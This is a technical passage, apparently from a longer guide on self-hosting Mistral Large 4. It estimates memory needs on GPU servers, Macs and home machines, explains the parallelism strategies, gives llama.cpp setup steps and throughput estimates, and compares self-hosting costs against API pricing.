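Eight H200s don't have enough memory to run Large 4 in FP8, but they are the easiest configuration to choose by mistake because their total memory is larger than the checkpoint. Even if vLLM could use 95% of that memory, only 12 GB would remain after loading the weights, or 1.5 GB per GPU, which is too little for the buffers alone. vLLM's recipe for Large 3 uses this server for FP8 by default, so a company that bought one for Large 3 needs a second server to run Large 4 in the same format.

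Alternatively, the eight H200s could run the NVFP4 version, which would leave plenty of memory free. H200s can't do 4-bit arithmetic, but NVIDIA lists even older GPUs for Large 3's NVFP4 version. On such GPUs, the software can store the weights at 4 bits and convert them to a larger format before multiplying, which saves memory but doesn't speed up the arithmetic. This may well work for Large 4 too, but Hugging Face's guide says the NVFP4 checkpoint targets Blackwell GPUs, and the H200 is from the previous generation.

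CodeReport Global mentions Hacker News users asking about four H200s. Four of them can't hold the NVFP4 weights, even without a cache. Unsloth's 424 GB file would fit, but it would run on llama.cpp, which is a weaker choice than vLLM for serving many people.

Four B200s might be just enough. vLLM's recipe for Large 3 uses four for NVFP4, but the configurations listed for Large 4 start at eight. By the advertised capacity, the 85% share leaves 2 GB for everything except the weights. The real figure is probably higher, because GPU makers tend to count memory in binary units. For example, NVIDIA's monitoring tool reports 81,559 MiB, or 85.5 GB, for an H100 sold as 80 GB. If the B200 is similar, four of them hold 773 GB, and the 85% share leaves about 47 GB, or 12 GB per GPU. That is enough for the buffers and perhaps one fairly long conversation.

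Neither H200 set-up would have enough memory, even with capacity counted in binary units. Eight H200s would still be about 30 GB short for FP8 at 85%, and four would hold slightly less than 610 GB. By this arithmetic, four B300s are the smallest of these set-ups with comfortable room for NVFP4.

Eight B200s can hold the FP8 weights too, but the FP8 command probably won't work on them as written. vLLM's recipe lists the weights at about 128 GiB (137 GB) per GPU, slightly more than an eighth of the checkpoint, possibly because every GPU needs a full copy of some parts. That leaves 16 GB of the 153 GB that vLLM is allowed to use on a B200.

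The command sets no limit on text length, so vLLM would default to the model's full 1,048,576 tokens. It normally won't start unless the cache has room for at least one text of the maximum length. Without decode-context parallelism, that takes about 87 GB on every GPU, by the earlier cache estimate. Even B300s, with about 86 GB left each, would be borderline. A limit of 131,072 tokens reduces this to 11 GB. CodeReport Global sensibly recommends starting with a short context and few simultaneous users.

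The vLLM recipe also has a version with the experts in MXFP4, made with AMD's Quark tool, at about 578 GB. MXFP4 stores one 8-bit scale for every 32 weights, while NVFP4 stores one for every 16, so MXFP4 needs a quarter of a bit less per weight. For the estimated 1,030 billion parameters in the routed experts, that comes to

1,030 × 10⁹ × 0.25 / 8 ≈ 32 GB.

The two files differ by 32 GB. This is good evidence that the estimate of the experts' size is right, assuming both files store the other layers the same way.

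### How eight GPUs share the work

Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices across GPUs. An expert's first two matrices produce an intermediate list of numbers, and the third turns that list into the output. With eight GPUs, each stores the parts of the first two matrices that produce one-eighth of the list, and the part of the third that uses that eighth. Each GPU then has a partial sum for every number in the output, and the GPUs add these together before the next step. If the full calculation for one number is 2 × 3 + 4 × 1 = 10, one GPU might contribute the 6 and another the 4.

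The GPUs usually exchange data twice per layer, once after attention and once after the feed-forward step, which makes 144 exchanges per token in a model with 72 layers. Each exchange carries only about 14 KB for one token if the hidden state has 7,168 numbers. But if each takes 10 microseconds, together they add 1.4 milliseconds per token, more than twice the time eight B200s need to read the weights. Tensor parallelism therefore works best inside one server, over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs.

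Expert parallelism divides the experts among the GPUs without splitting any individual expert. Large 4 reportedly has 128 routed experts per layer, so each of eight GPUs would store 16 of them. Each GPU processes the tokens routed to its experts, and the server then combines the results. In vLLM, enabling expert parallelism changes only how the GPUs share the experts, and tensor parallelism still splits the attention weights.

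Expert parallelism keeps each expert whole on one GPU, so its matrices are large enough to multiply efficiently, whereas tensor parallelism cuts every expert into eight thin slices. But expert parallelism spreads the work unevenly. One token's four experts sit on about 3.3 of the eight GPUs on average, so the rest have no routed expert to run in that layer. This makes expert parallelism a poor choice for a single user. With dozens of users, every GPU has work, although a GPU with several popular experts can still delay the others.

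Decode-context parallelism divides the KV cache by position in the text. In a conversation of 80,000 tokens, each of eight GPUs might store the entries for 10,000. When the model writes the next token, each GPU runs attention over its own entries and returns two things, a weighted average o and the total of the weights behind it, Z. The exact result for the whole text is

o = (Z₁o₁ + Z₂o₂ + … + Z₈o₈) / (Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z₈).

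If two GPUs have totals of 3 and 1 and averages of 0.8 and 0.4, the result is (3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.4) / 4 = 0.7. Splitting the cache this way doesn't make the answer less accurate, but it adds another exchange between GPUs in each layer.

Without decode-context parallelism, Large 4's compressed attention requires every GPU to hold its own copy of the cache, which is about 174 GB for the 16 full conversations in the NVFP4 example. vLLM's recipe puts the NVFP4 weights at about 76 GiB (82 GB) per GPU, which leaves 71 GB of the 85% share of a B200's memory, so the full cache doesn't fit. Dividing it among all eight GPUs takes 22 GB on each. Dividing it among four would also fit, at 44 GB each, but dividing it between two would not.

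By this estimate, the cache memory could hold about three times as many full conversations as the example allows. The limit of 16 may be meant to keep answers fast for each user, or it may just be a cautious choice.

Other large models also use decode-context parallelism. vLLM's *Release v0.28.0* lists it among its improvements for Kimi K3, and vLLM (2026) applies it to the indexer of MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, a component that Large 4 also has.

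The 16 H200s are in two servers, so the model needs a further split between them. A common method is pipeline parallelism, in which one server stores the first 36 layers and the other stores the last 36. The hidden state crosses the network only once per token, so a slower connection does little harm. With a single user, only one server works at a time, so the second adds memory but little speed. With several users, one server can work on some requests while the other works on the rest.

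NVIDIA describes a smaller set-up in which vLLM runs another large model, GLM-5.3, on two DGX Stations. A fast network card lets each machine read and write the other's memory directly.

### Why more users make the server more efficient

When several users are waiting for answers, the server writes one token for each of them in the same pass through the model. If two tokens need the same expert, the GPUs read that expert's weights once and use them for both. With uniform, independent routing, n tokens use on average

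128 × (1 − (124/128)ⁿ)

experts in each layer. That gives 51 experts for 16 tokens and 111 for 64.

The table applies this to the NVFP4 checkpoint on eight B200s, which have a combined memory bandwidth of 64,000 GB/s. It counts 4.5 bits per weight for the experts and 8 bits for everything else, and assumes the GPUs share the reading evenly. It leaves out the KV cache, the arithmetic and communication between GPUs, so its figures are upper limits that no real server will reach.

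| Sequences | Experts read per layer | Weights read per pass | Weights read per token | Most tokens/s in total | Most tokens/s per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 38 GB | 38 GB | 1,680 | 1,680 |
| 16 | 51 | 251 GB | 16 GB | 4,080 | 255 |
| 64 | 111 | 524 GB | 8.2 GB | 7,800 | 122 |
| 256 | 128 | 599 GB | 2.3 GB | 27,300 | 107 |

Serving 16 users at once raises the ceiling on Large 4's total output to only 2.4 times its single-user level, because most of the tokens require additional experts to be read. A dense model would read the same weights for 16 tokens as for one, so its total output could rise sixteenfold. Large 4's gains are larger once the server is already reading nearly all the experts. Going from 64 to 256 sequences adds only 14% to the data read and makes the ceiling 3.5 times as high.

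A mixture of experts this large therefore needs many simultaneous users to use its hardware fully. A team of ten developers will get quick answers from eight B200s but use only a fraction of the server's capacity. The NVFP4 example, with its limit of 16 sequences, also underuses its server. Raising the limit should increase total output substantially, as long as most conversations are well below 131,072 tokens.

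Real routing is uneven, so a batch probably uses somewhat fewer experts than the formula predicts. This helps most at 16 or 64 sequences and hardly at all at 256. Long texts reduce the benefit of batching because each conversation has its own cache to read. At 128,000 tokens, each conversation's cache adds about 1.4 GB to every pass. Sixteen conversations add about 22 GB, which is small next to 251 GB of weights. The caches for 256 conversations would total about 360 GB and wouldn't fit in memory.

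While the server processes a new prompt, the answers it is already generating for other users slow down. Eight B200s have a combined peak of about 36,000 trillion operations per second at 8-bit precision. At a third of that rate, the part of the arithmetic that uses the model's weights takes less than a second for a 100,000-token prompt, compared with nearly nine minutes on an M3 Ultra.

vLLM's `--max-num-batched-tokens` option limits how many tokens the server processes in one pass. NVIDIA's page for Large 3 explains that a higher value increases total output but makes users wait longer. For a chat service, a lower value avoids noticeable pauses. For overnight jobs, where nobody is watching the text appear, a higher one makes more sense.

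### What throughput to expect

The guides' configurations are good evidence that the model loads and answers requests on the listed hardware, but much weaker evidence of how fast it will run for a particular group of users. For instance, the NVFP4 example permits 16 sequences of 131,072 tokens, but 16 people with prompts of that length might still find the server too slow.

Published speeds are mostly for other models, and many are given as ratios between systems. vLLM reports that NVIDIA's new Vera Rubin NVL72 system delivers 7.8 times the throughput per GPU of the older GB200 NVL72 on AgentX, a test with agent workloads, at the same speed for each user. It also reports up to 3.7 times the throughput of the GB300 NVL72 for a model that handles images, in the MLPerf benchmark. Some of these gains should carry over to Large 4, but vLLM's post lists models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and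 MiniMax as supported on the new system, and none from Mistral. A ratio measured on another model can't be converted into tokens per second for Large 4.

A throughput figure is useful only if it is reported with the hardware, the checkpoint, the number of simultaneous sequences and the lengths of the prompts and answers. Without these, "5,000 tokens per second" could mean 20 people getting 250 each or 500 people getting 10 each. Some figures also count prompt tokens, which a server processes far faster than it generates new ones.

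It is better to measure the server with requests like the ones it will handle. vLLM's `vllm bench serve` command sends simulated traffic and records the total output and the delay before each answer begins. The prompts should be real ones if possible, because random text may use the experts in unusual proportions. They should also vary about as much as real requests do. If the test repeats the same prompt, prefix caching lets the server skip nearly all of the prefill, and the measured performance will be much better than what users will experience.

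## Running it on workstations and home machines: guides and reported results

Someone running Mistral Large 4 at home usually can't fit all the weights in GPU memory, so they need a GGUF file and llama.cpp instead of vLLM. Guides explain how to do this, but measured speeds for Large 4 on personal machines are hard to find. CodeReport Global says it didn't run the model for its guide. The best measurements come from other models, and they suggest real speeds will be well below the calculated maximums.

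### What llama.cpp supports

Unsloth gives no build number for the llama.cpp version its guide requires, and it is unclear when the main version of llama.cpp gained support for Large 4. Hugging Face's guide already covered GGUF files on 30 October, the day after the release, so some version could presumably run the model by then. ggml-org, the organisation behind llama.cpp, publishes its own GGUF files of Large 4, which is good evidence of official support. Digital Matters lists its 2-bit file at 381 GB and its 4-bit file at 635 GB, both slightly larger than Unsloth's.

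A llama.cpp build that runs Large 3 may be too old for Large 4. NewReleases' *github ggml-org/llama.cpp b7315* shows that build b7315 added a scaling step for Large 3 to the existing code for DeepSeek's architecture. Large 4 also needs sparse attention and LeRoPE. A build that doesn't recognise a model stops with an error when loading the file, so it's worth updating llama.cpp before downloading several hundred gigabytes.

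Unsloth's download page has an install script for macOS and Linux, and Windows users can install llama.cpp through WinGet. This command then downloads the model and starts a local server with a chat page:

`llama serve -hf unsloth/Mistral-Large-4-1T-A52B-GGUF:UD-Q4_K_XL`

Replacing `serve` with `cli` runs the model in the terminal instead. The label after the colon selects the file. The example uses the label for the 605 GB version, which doesn't fit on a 512 GB machine. `UD-Q2_K_XL` selects the 378 GB file and `UD-IQ1_S` the 233 GB one.

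A few other settings matter on every machine:

- `-c 32768` limits the context to 32,768 tokens. Without a limit, llama.cpp may try to reserve memory for the full million.
- `--temp 1.0 --top-p 0.95` sets the sampling Mistral recommends. Unsloth adds `--top-k 0 --min-p 0.0`, which turns off two other filters that llama.cpp normally applies.
- `--chat-template-kwargs '{"reasoning_effort":"low"}'` shortens the reasoning. Unsloth suggests low effort for quick chat, medium for everyday tasks and high for agentic coding.

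Unsloth's own desktop app chooses most of these automatically.

Image support is less clear. Unsloth says its example file is for text inference. For other models, llama.cpp reads the vision encoder from a separate file, usually with `mmproj` in its name, so image input needs both such a file for Large 4 and code that supports its encoder.

The full context may also be impractical to use, because a build could load the model without supporting its sparse attention, which would make long texts much slower to process.

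### Testing the memory guidance

The table compares Unsloth's memory figures with the file sizes. The last column adds 41 GB to each file size, the amount the earlier budget set aside for everything except the weights.

| Precision | Unsloth's figure | Files | Left after the weights | Needed for 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-bit | 256–270 GB | 233 and 260 GB | 23 and 10 GB | 274 and 301 GB |
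| 2-bit | 310–390 GB | 302 and 378 GB | 8 and 12 GB | 343 and 419 GB |
| 3-bit | 435–500 GB | 424 and 493 GB | 11 and 7 GB | 465 and 534 GB |
| 4-bit | 630 GB | 605 GB | 25 GB | 646 GB |
| 8-bit | 1.2 TB | 1,115 GB | 85 GB | 1,156 GB |

Only Unsloth's 8-bit figure leaves enough memory for that budget. The others are better read as minimums for short texts on a machine running nothing else. About 10 GB is enough for 8,000 tokens of context without images, 5 GB of buffers and 4 GB for a system without a desktop, and most of Unsloth's figures allow roughly that much. The 4-bit figure applies only to Unsloth's own file, since ggml-org's 4-bit file alone takes 635 GB.

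A "256 GB" machine normally has 256 GiB of memory, or 275 GB, so the smallest file leaves 42 GB free rather than 23. Even the 274 GB budget barely fits. On a Mac, though, the GPU can't use all of that memory by default.

### A Mac with a lot of memory

Apple's current Mac Studio went on sale on 22 September. The M5 Max version has at most 128 GB of memory, too little for any of these files. *M6 Mac mini vs M5 Pro vs M5 Max vs M5 Ultra* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the M5 Ultra version with 96, 256 or 512 GB, though Apple didn't plan to deliver the 512 GB model until late October. Popular AI recommends 256 GB for very large models and thinks very few people need 512 GB, but 256 GB is the bare minimum for Large 4.

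On Macs with large memory, the GPU can by default use three-quarters of the memory on macOS 15 and about 74–78% on macOS 26 and later, according to Owen's *How Much Mac Memory a 30B or 70B Local Model Needs* (2026). On a 256 GB Mac that is between 203 and 214 GB, so the 233 GB file doesn't fit until the owner raises the limit.

The steps for a 256 GB Mac are:

1. Close other programs and run `sudo sysctl iogpu.wired_limit_mb=245760`. This gives the GPU 240 GiB and leaves 16 GiB for macOS.
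2. Start llama.cpp with the `UD-IQ1_S` file and `-c 32768`.
3. Look for `recommendedMaxWorkingSetSize` in the startup messages, where llama.cpp prints the limit that applies.
4. Add the setting to `/etc/sysctl.conf` if it works, because otherwise it resets at every restart.

The new limit is 258 GB. The weights, vision encoder, buffers and a 32,768-token cache take about 249 GB, which leaves 9 GB. A context of 128,000 tokens would use up the remainder. The file should fit on this machine, as Unsloth says, but only with a changed system setting and little else running.

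A 512 GB Mac should run the 378 GB file with 128,000 tokens of context without any changes to macOS, since this needs about 403 GB and the default memory limit is at least 407 GB.

The 493 GB file is probably too big for one Mac. Raising the limit to 480 GiB would leave 22 GB free, which might be enough for a short context. But Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026) concludes that a different 493 GB model can't fit on a single 512 GB machine once intermediate results are included. The 424 GB file is a safer maximum.

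The M5 Ultra reads memory at 1.2 TB/s, against 819 GB/s for the older M3 Ultra. That raises the maximum generation speed for the 378 GB file from 31 tokens per second to about 46. Prefill improves even more, because the new GPU has dedicated hardware for multiplying matrices. In Apple's tests on two dense models, the M5 Ultra produced the first token up to 4.6 times as fast. With a 4.6-fold speedup, a 100,000-token prompt would take about two minutes to process, instead of the nearly nine calculated for an M3 Ultra. Neither time includes attention.

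### Two or more linked machines

Unsloth also suggests running the smallest file on a pair of DGX Sparks. Each has 128 GB of unified memory (RigBase, *DGX Spark*, 2026) and runs its own operating system. Half the file takes about 117 GB, which leaves 11 GB per machine, or 21 GB if all 128 GiB are usable. With 11 GB, there is room for an operating system without a desktop, small buffers and a context of perhaps 32,000 tokens.

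llama.cpp can use a second machine over the network through a feature called RPC:

1. Connect the two Sparks with a cable between their fast network ports.
2. Build llama.cpp with `-DGGML_RPC=ON` on both, along with CUDA support.
3. Start the RPC server program on the second Spark.
4. Start the model on the first with `--rpc` and the second machine's address, `-ngl 99` to put every layer in GPU-accessible memory, and a short context.

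The connection has no password or encryption, so it belongs on a private network. llama.cpp normally divides the model by layers, and the `--tensor-split` option controls the division. Each layer of the smallest file takes about 3.2 GB, so moving one from a full machine to the other can determine whether the model loads.

With layers split this way, the Sparks work one at a time, and the 233 GB file can run at no more than about 12 tokens per second. A third Spark would make room for the 302 GB file, which has less than half the smallest file's KLD. A fourth would make room for the 378 GB file.

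Linked Macs can hold much larger files. Apple ran Muse Spark Open, a mixture-of-experts model with 816 billion parameters, on two and four Mac Studios. It used MLX, its open-source software for running models on Macs, and Thunderbolt cables with RDMA, which lets one machine access another's memory directly. Apple tested pipeline and tensor parallelism on two Macs, and tensor parallelism on four.

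Two 512 GB Macs would have more than enough memory for Large 4's 605 GB file. But MLX needs its own version of a model, and Digital Matters' list of published Large 4 versions doesn't include one. For now, llama.cpp's RPC is the more likely option for Macs too, though it lacks the speed gain of Apple's tensor parallelism.

### A server board and one GPU

A server board with 12 memory channels can hold far more memory than a Mac. Twelve 32 GB modules make 384 GiB, or 412 GB. The routed experts in the 378 GB file take up about 363 GB, so they fit in RAM with 49 GB left for everything else. Twelve 64 GB modules can hold the 605 GB file or the 784 GB one. A server board is the most practical way to run a 4-bit version on a single home machine.

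The main settings for llama.cpp are:

- `-ngl 99` assigns all layers to the GPU.
- `--cpu-moe` overrides that for the routed experts and keeps them in RAM. The attention weights and shared experts stay on the GPU.
- `-c 65536` reserves a moderate context, which the program also keeps on the GPU.
- `-b 4096 -ub 4096` processes the prompt in larger batches.
- `-t` sets the number of CPU threads, and the number of physical cores is a good first value.

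On an RTX 5090 with 32 GB, the always-used weights take about 15 GB, a 65,536-token cache takes 6 GB, and the vision encoder brings the total to about 24 GB. The rest is available for buffers. Any spare space is more useful for context than for experts. `--n-cpu-moe` can put some layers' experts on the GPU and keep the others in RAM, but each layer's experts take 5 GB in the 378 GB file, and moving one layer to the GPU reduces the reading from RAM by only 1.4%.

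The batch setting makes a much bigger difference on long prompts, because llama.cpp may copy the experts to the GPU again for every batch. For 100,000 tokens, the copying takes about 18 minutes at the normal 512 tokens per batch, but less than two and a half minutes at 4,096. Someone who runs out of GPU memory can try 2,048.

Every memory channel also needs a module. Six 64 GB modules have the same capacity as twelve 32 GB ones, but on a 12-channel board they provide only half the bandwidth. The maximum speed for the 378 GB file then falls from 37 to about 22 tokens per second.

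On boards with two processors, each processor reads its own RAM faster than the other's, so doubling the memory channels doesn't double the speed. The setting `--numa distribute` spreads the work across both, but llama.cpp may run faster on one processor if the file fits in that processor's RAM.

### Streaming experts from an SSD

A model can still run if its file is larger than RAM. By default, llama.cpp maps the file into memory, so the operating system reads each part from disk when the program first uses it. When RAM fills up, the system drops parts that the program hasn't used recently and reads them again later. It doesn't write them back to disk, so this causes hardly any wear on the SSD.

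The set-up is similar to the one for a server board:

1. Put the GGUF file on the fastest internal SSD.
2. Use `-ngl 99 --cpu-moe` to keep the always-used weights on the GPU.
3. Leave memory mapping on. The options `--no-mmap` and `--mlock` both try to put everything in RAM, which defeats the purpose.
4. Choose a short context and low reasoning effort.

On a desktop PC with an RTX 5090 and 128 GB of RAM running the 233 GB file, RAM can hold about half of the experts. Each token uses 6.8 GB of expert weights, so if routing is even, the PC has to read about 3.4 GB per token from the SSD. At the SSD's theoretical 16 GB/s, the maximum speed is about 4 tokens per second.

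The actual speed is likely to be much lower. Each token uses 288 routed experts, and each expert is about 24 MB in this file, split into three matrices. An SSD can read pieces of that size efficiently if a program requests many at once. With memory mapping, the system mostly requests data only when the calculation reaches it, so the disk is idle part of the time. At an effective 4 GB/s, the same PC would generate about one token per second.

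Software made for streaming can do better by requesting all the chosen experts together and keeping frequently used ones in RAM. The colibri project uses this approach to run GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, on a machine with 25 GB of memory. The same should be possible for Large 4, whose always-used weights take about 15 GB, but someone would have to add support for its architecture. With the smallest file and every expert read from disk at 4 GB/s, such a machine would generate roughly one token every two seconds, so a reasoning trace of 5,000 tokens would take more than two and a half hours.

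Long prompts are even less practical. The program processes a prompt in batches, usually of 512 tokens, and each batch uses nearly all 218 GB of experts. If the system has dropped each part from memory by the time it is needed again, reading the experts takes 14 seconds per batch at full SSD speed, or about 45 minutes for 100,000 tokens. At 4 GB/s, it takes three hours. Streaming is best for short questions when the user can wait for the answer, and unsuitable for coding agents.

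### Measured speeds from similar set-ups

These models are stand-ins for Mistral Large 4. Muse Spark Open is the closest in size, with 42 billion active parameters to Large 4's 52 billion. Qwen4 35B-A3B is much smaller, with about 3 billion. The Qwen4 results come from RigBase, a site that collects speed reports, and the Mac results are in its *Mac and MacBook local AI* (2026).

| Model and machine | File and test | Measured tokens/s | Calculated ceiling |
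|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark Open, four M5 Ultra Mac Studios | 493 GB NVFP4, 8,192-token context | 36 | 190 |
| Qwen4, M5 Max with 64 GB | Best result without drafting | 124 | about 360 |
| Qwen4, MacBook Pro with M5 Max and 128 GB | 4-bit MLX, 512-token prompt | 75 | about 360 |
| Qwen4, one DGX Spark | FP8, with drafting | 79 | 91 without drafting |

The Muse Spark result comes from Apple, the MacBook result from Unsloth, and the Spark result from Mia's AI Lab. Each ceiling is the machine's bandwidth divided by the size of the active weights. The ceilings for the M5 Max assume a 4-bit file and the faster version of the chip.

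Apple's four Macs reached only about a fifth of their combined theoretical maximum speed. Each token took 28 milliseconds, though reading the weights should take only about 5. Much of the remaining time was probably spent exchanging data between the machines, which have to wait for one another in every layer. Adding more Macs would reduce the time spent reading weights but leave most of the other 23 milliseconds.

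A single machine avoids that delay but still loses time. The GPU runs many small operations per layer, each of which takes time to start, and the experts can't run until the router has chosen them. On the M5 Max, reading Qwen4's active weights takes about 3 milliseconds per token, but the two measured speeds correspond to 8 and 13 milliseconds, a loss of 5 to 10. Large 4 has 72 layers and is likely to lose more than a small model, so the next table includes a loss of 5 to 20 milliseconds per token.

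| Set-up | File | Ceiling | Estimated tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| M5 Ultra, 256 GB | 233 GB | 55 | 26–43 |
| M5 Ultra, 512 GB | 378 GB | 46 | 24–37 |
| M3 Ultra, 512 GB | 378 GB | 31 | 19–27 |
| 12-channel server with an RTX 5090 | 378 GB | 37 | 18–25 |
| Two DGX Sparks | 233 GB | 12 | 10–12 |

The server estimate also assumes that the CPU gets 70% of its theoretical RAM bandwidth. Unpacking the IQ formats could further slow inference with the 233 GB files. These figures are rough, but they show that a fixed delay per token matters most on fast machines. The Sparks need 80 milliseconds to read the weights for one token, so another 5 or 10 milliseconds hardly changes the result.

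Bandwidth doesn't fully explain the results of Apple's single-machine tests either. The M5 Ultra generated text 1.6 times as fast as the M3 Ultra with only 1.47 times the bandwidth. The newer chip apparently also spends less time on other work.

For prefill, RigBase lists the M5 Max at 3,136 to 6,001 tokens per second on a 4,096-token Qwen4 prompt. Large 4 needs about 17 times as much arithmetic per token as Qwen4, and an M5 Ultra has roughly twice the processing power of an M5 Max. Scaling for both gives an estimate of 360 to 690 tokens per second for Large 4 on an M5 Ultra. At that rate, a 100,000-token prompt would take between two and a half and five minutes, plus the extra time for attention. That is somewhat slower than the two minutes implied by Apple's best speed-up, but much faster than the M3 Ultra estimate.

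### How far to trust a reported speed

One of the two M5 Max prefill results is almost twice as fast as the other, though both machines have the same number of GPU cores and ran the same type of file. Their memory sizes differ, but that shouldn't matter for a model that fits easily in both. RigBase notes that many of its Mac reports don't record whether the machine was a laptop or a desktop, and a laptop may slow down as it heats up. Different software versions could also explain the gap, but one report from each machine isn't enough to tell.

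Results measured with drafting can overstate how fast a machine runs other models. The Spark's 79 tokens per second seems to be 87% of its ceiling, but the test used DFlash2, which is apparently a drafting method. The M5 Pro's best Qwen4 results are 85.5 tokens per second with drafting and 33.9 without it, though they come from machines with different amounts of memory. Large 4 may have no draft network, so the results without drafting are the better comparison.

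Results from short tests also call for caution. llama.cpp's benchmark program, `llama-bench`, normally processes a 512-token prompt and separately generates 128 tokens from an empty context. Apple's example command also generates only 128 tokens, though after an 8,192-token prompt. Neither test resembles running a coding agent with 100,000 tokens in its context. Repeating a short test is especially misleading on a machine that streams the model from an SSD, because the experts it needs may already be in RAM from the previous run.

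Failed attempts rarely show up in these collections, because someone whose machine runs out of memory has no speed to submit. RigBase checks its numbers against the original source, which catches copying errors, but it doesn't repeat the test. A single successful report is still good evidence that a particular file loads on a particular machine with a particular build, and even that would be useful for Large 4.

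A new owner can learn most by running `llama-bench` with an empty context and again with `-d 128000`, which fills the context before measuring. By the earlier calculation, an M3 Ultra's maximum speed should fall only from 31 to 30 tokens per second if sparse attention works, but to 22 if the program reads the whole cache. A drop of a quarter or more would suggest that the installed build doesn't yet use sparse attention properly.

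## What self-hosting costs, what it buys and what the licence allows

According to its documentation, Mistral charges $0.70 per million input tokens for Large 4, $0.07 per million cached input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens. Cached input is text the API processed in an earlier request. A machine that generates 15 tokens per second produces about 1.3 million tokens in 24 hours, and the same output would cost about $2.70 from Mistral.

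### What the tokens of a coding agent are worth

That figure leaves out the input, which makes up most of a coding agent's bill. Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code and takes 40 steps. It writes 500 tokens per step, and every step after the first adds 1,500 tokens of files and test results. The API charges for the whole conversation again at every step, although most of it is cached.

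| | Tokens | API price |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 20,000 | $0.04 |
| New input | 78,500 | $0.05 |
| Cached input | 2.28 million | $0.16 |
| **Total** | **2.38 million** | **$0.26** |

The session costs about $12.80 per million output tokens, six times the output price. At that rate, the machine that generates 15 tokens per second does up to $16.60 worth of work a day. Cached input costs almost nothing on a home machine that keeps its KV cache between steps, so running agents is the best reason to own hardware.

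Test results suggest a similar ratio. *Mistral*, a comparison page from the independent benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, lists an average cost of $2.06 and an average time of 20 minutes per task in the company's Intelligence Index. *Mistral Large 4: offen, europäisch, nicht vorn* (KIberblick, 2026) cites Artificial Analysis' measured speed of 161 tokens per second. At that speed, the model would write roughly 193,000 output tokens in 20 minutes, which would account for $0.41 of the $2.06. A home machine writing 30 tokens per second would need almost two hours for the same output.

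Other uses are worth less. Artificial Analysis bases its average prices on seven cached and two new input tokens for every output token. At Mistral's prices, that mix costs $3.99 per million output tokens.

### Two home machines

Memory prices change quickly, so the hardware prices are round assumptions to be replaced with a current quote. The table assumes that each machine costs $15,000 and lasts four years, and that electricity costs $0.20 per kWh. Both machines run the 378 GB file at speeds within the ranges estimated earlier.

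| | Mac Studio, M5 Ultra, 512 GB | 12-channel server with an RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price per day | $10.27 | $10.27 |
| Assumed power | 250 W | 800 W |
| Electricity per day | $1.20 | $3.84 |
| Assumed writing speed | 30 tokens/s | 20 tokens/s |
| API price of a day's output alone | $5.44 | $3.63 |
| API price of a day of coding sessions | about $27 | about $18 |

The last row includes prefill time. On the server, this adds nearly six seconds per step to copy the experts to the GPU.

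If the tokens are all that matters, the server would lose money even if it were free, because its electricity costs more than buying the same tokens from Mistral. The Mac's tokens are worth enough to cover its electricity, but not its purchase price.

For coding sessions, the Mac breaks even if it is used for nearly 10 hours a day for four years, and the server at nearly 18. After electricity, each hour of daily use saves about $1,560 over four years on the Mac and $850 on the server. Someone who runs agents for three hours a day would save about $4,700 with the Mac, before subtracting its purchase price. A 256 GB Mac running the 1-bit file should generate text at a similar speed, so it should save roughly the same amount per hour of daily use.

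This comparison favours the home machines because it values their tokens at the full API price, although they come from a compressed model and arrive at about a fifth of the speed. Counting the hardware's resale value would improve the result for self-hosting, but a fall in API prices would worsen it. Mistral's documentation at the preview listed input at $1.36 and output at $4.18, with a temporary discount of 50%. Three weeks later, the regular price had fallen to about the discounted level.

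### When a shared node breaks even

If a node with eight B200s rents for $4 per GPU-hour, electricity included, it costs $768 a day, or about $23,000 a month. A company whose monthly API bill for Large 4 is below that would spend more by renting the node. Each $1 change in the price per GPU-hour changes the daily cost by $192.

| Use | API price per million output tokens | Output needed per day | Average speed needed |
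|---|---|---|---|
| Output only | $2.10 | 366 million | 4,200 tokens/s |
| Artificial Analysis' mix | $3.99 | 192 million | 2,200 tokens/s |
| Coding sessions | $12.80 | 60 million | 690 tokens/s |

The theoretical maximum for 64 simultaneous requests is 7,800 tokens per second, so 690 looks attainable, but 4,200 would require a very busy and well-tuned server.

A developer whose agents run 40 of these sessions a day would pay Mistral about $10, so the rented node breaks even at about 75 developers. If the company can rent the node for only ten hours each working day, the daily cost falls to $320 and the break-even to about 31 developers. Together, they would need the same 690 tokens per second during working hours.

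Buying may be cheaper for a company that uses the node for years. At an assumed price of $450,000 spread over four years, the hardware costs $308 a day. NVIDIA rates its own eight-B200 server at up to 14.3 kW, so electricity adds at most $69 a day. Counting only working days, the total is up to $528 a day, which puts the break-even point at about 51 developers. Including half the time of an engineer who costs $150,000 a year raises it to about 80, and space, cooling and repairs raise it further.

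A smaller node would cut these costs. Stanciuc reports that the NVFP4 version runs on four B200s or B300s. Renting four at the same hourly price would lower the full-time break-even to about 38 developers. For long coding sessions, the extra memory of B300s is worth a somewhat higher rent.

### Reasons other than price

For most individuals and small teams the API is cheaper, so the case for self-hosting has to rest on something else.

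The most common reason to self-host is control over data. Maier says "whoever runs the weights decides where the data goes." He gives the example of Open Math OS, a research workspace from the SAIR Foundation that uses only open models so that its community can inspect them and keep control of its own data. In Mistral's release post, the consultancy Booz Allen says it can adapt the model for clients with strict rules on where data may be stored. According to Stanciuc, some customers have Large 4 probe their own applications for weaknesses. They have good reason to keep the resulting list of ways into their systems in-house.

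A rented node gives less control over data than owned hardware because it is still in someone else's building. If a rule forbids data from leaving the premises, only owned hardware will do, regardless of how its cost compares with the API price.

Mistral also stresses the freedom to customise the model. A company can train the weights further on its own documents or code and keep the result. But few companies have the hardware for that, and the same freedom lets anyone remove the model's safety training, as Maier points out.

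Self-hosting also gives a business independence from its supplier. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that Mistral is pitching the model to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI. A supplier can raise its prices, withdraw a model or change the model's behaviour, but a downloaded copy stays the same. Open weights also help customers who never download them. KIberblick lists OpenRouter, NVIDIA and Microsoft Foundry as other places to use Large 4, so a customer unhappy with Mistral's API can switch hosts without changing models.

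The API has advantages besides price. It runs the full model, and customers need no staff to maintain it and pay only while they use it. It also receives safety updates automatically. Mistral has seen signs that the model could make it easier to attack other people's systems, and plans to tighten its safeguards over the coming months. KIberblick notes that self-hosters get such changes only if they install a new version.

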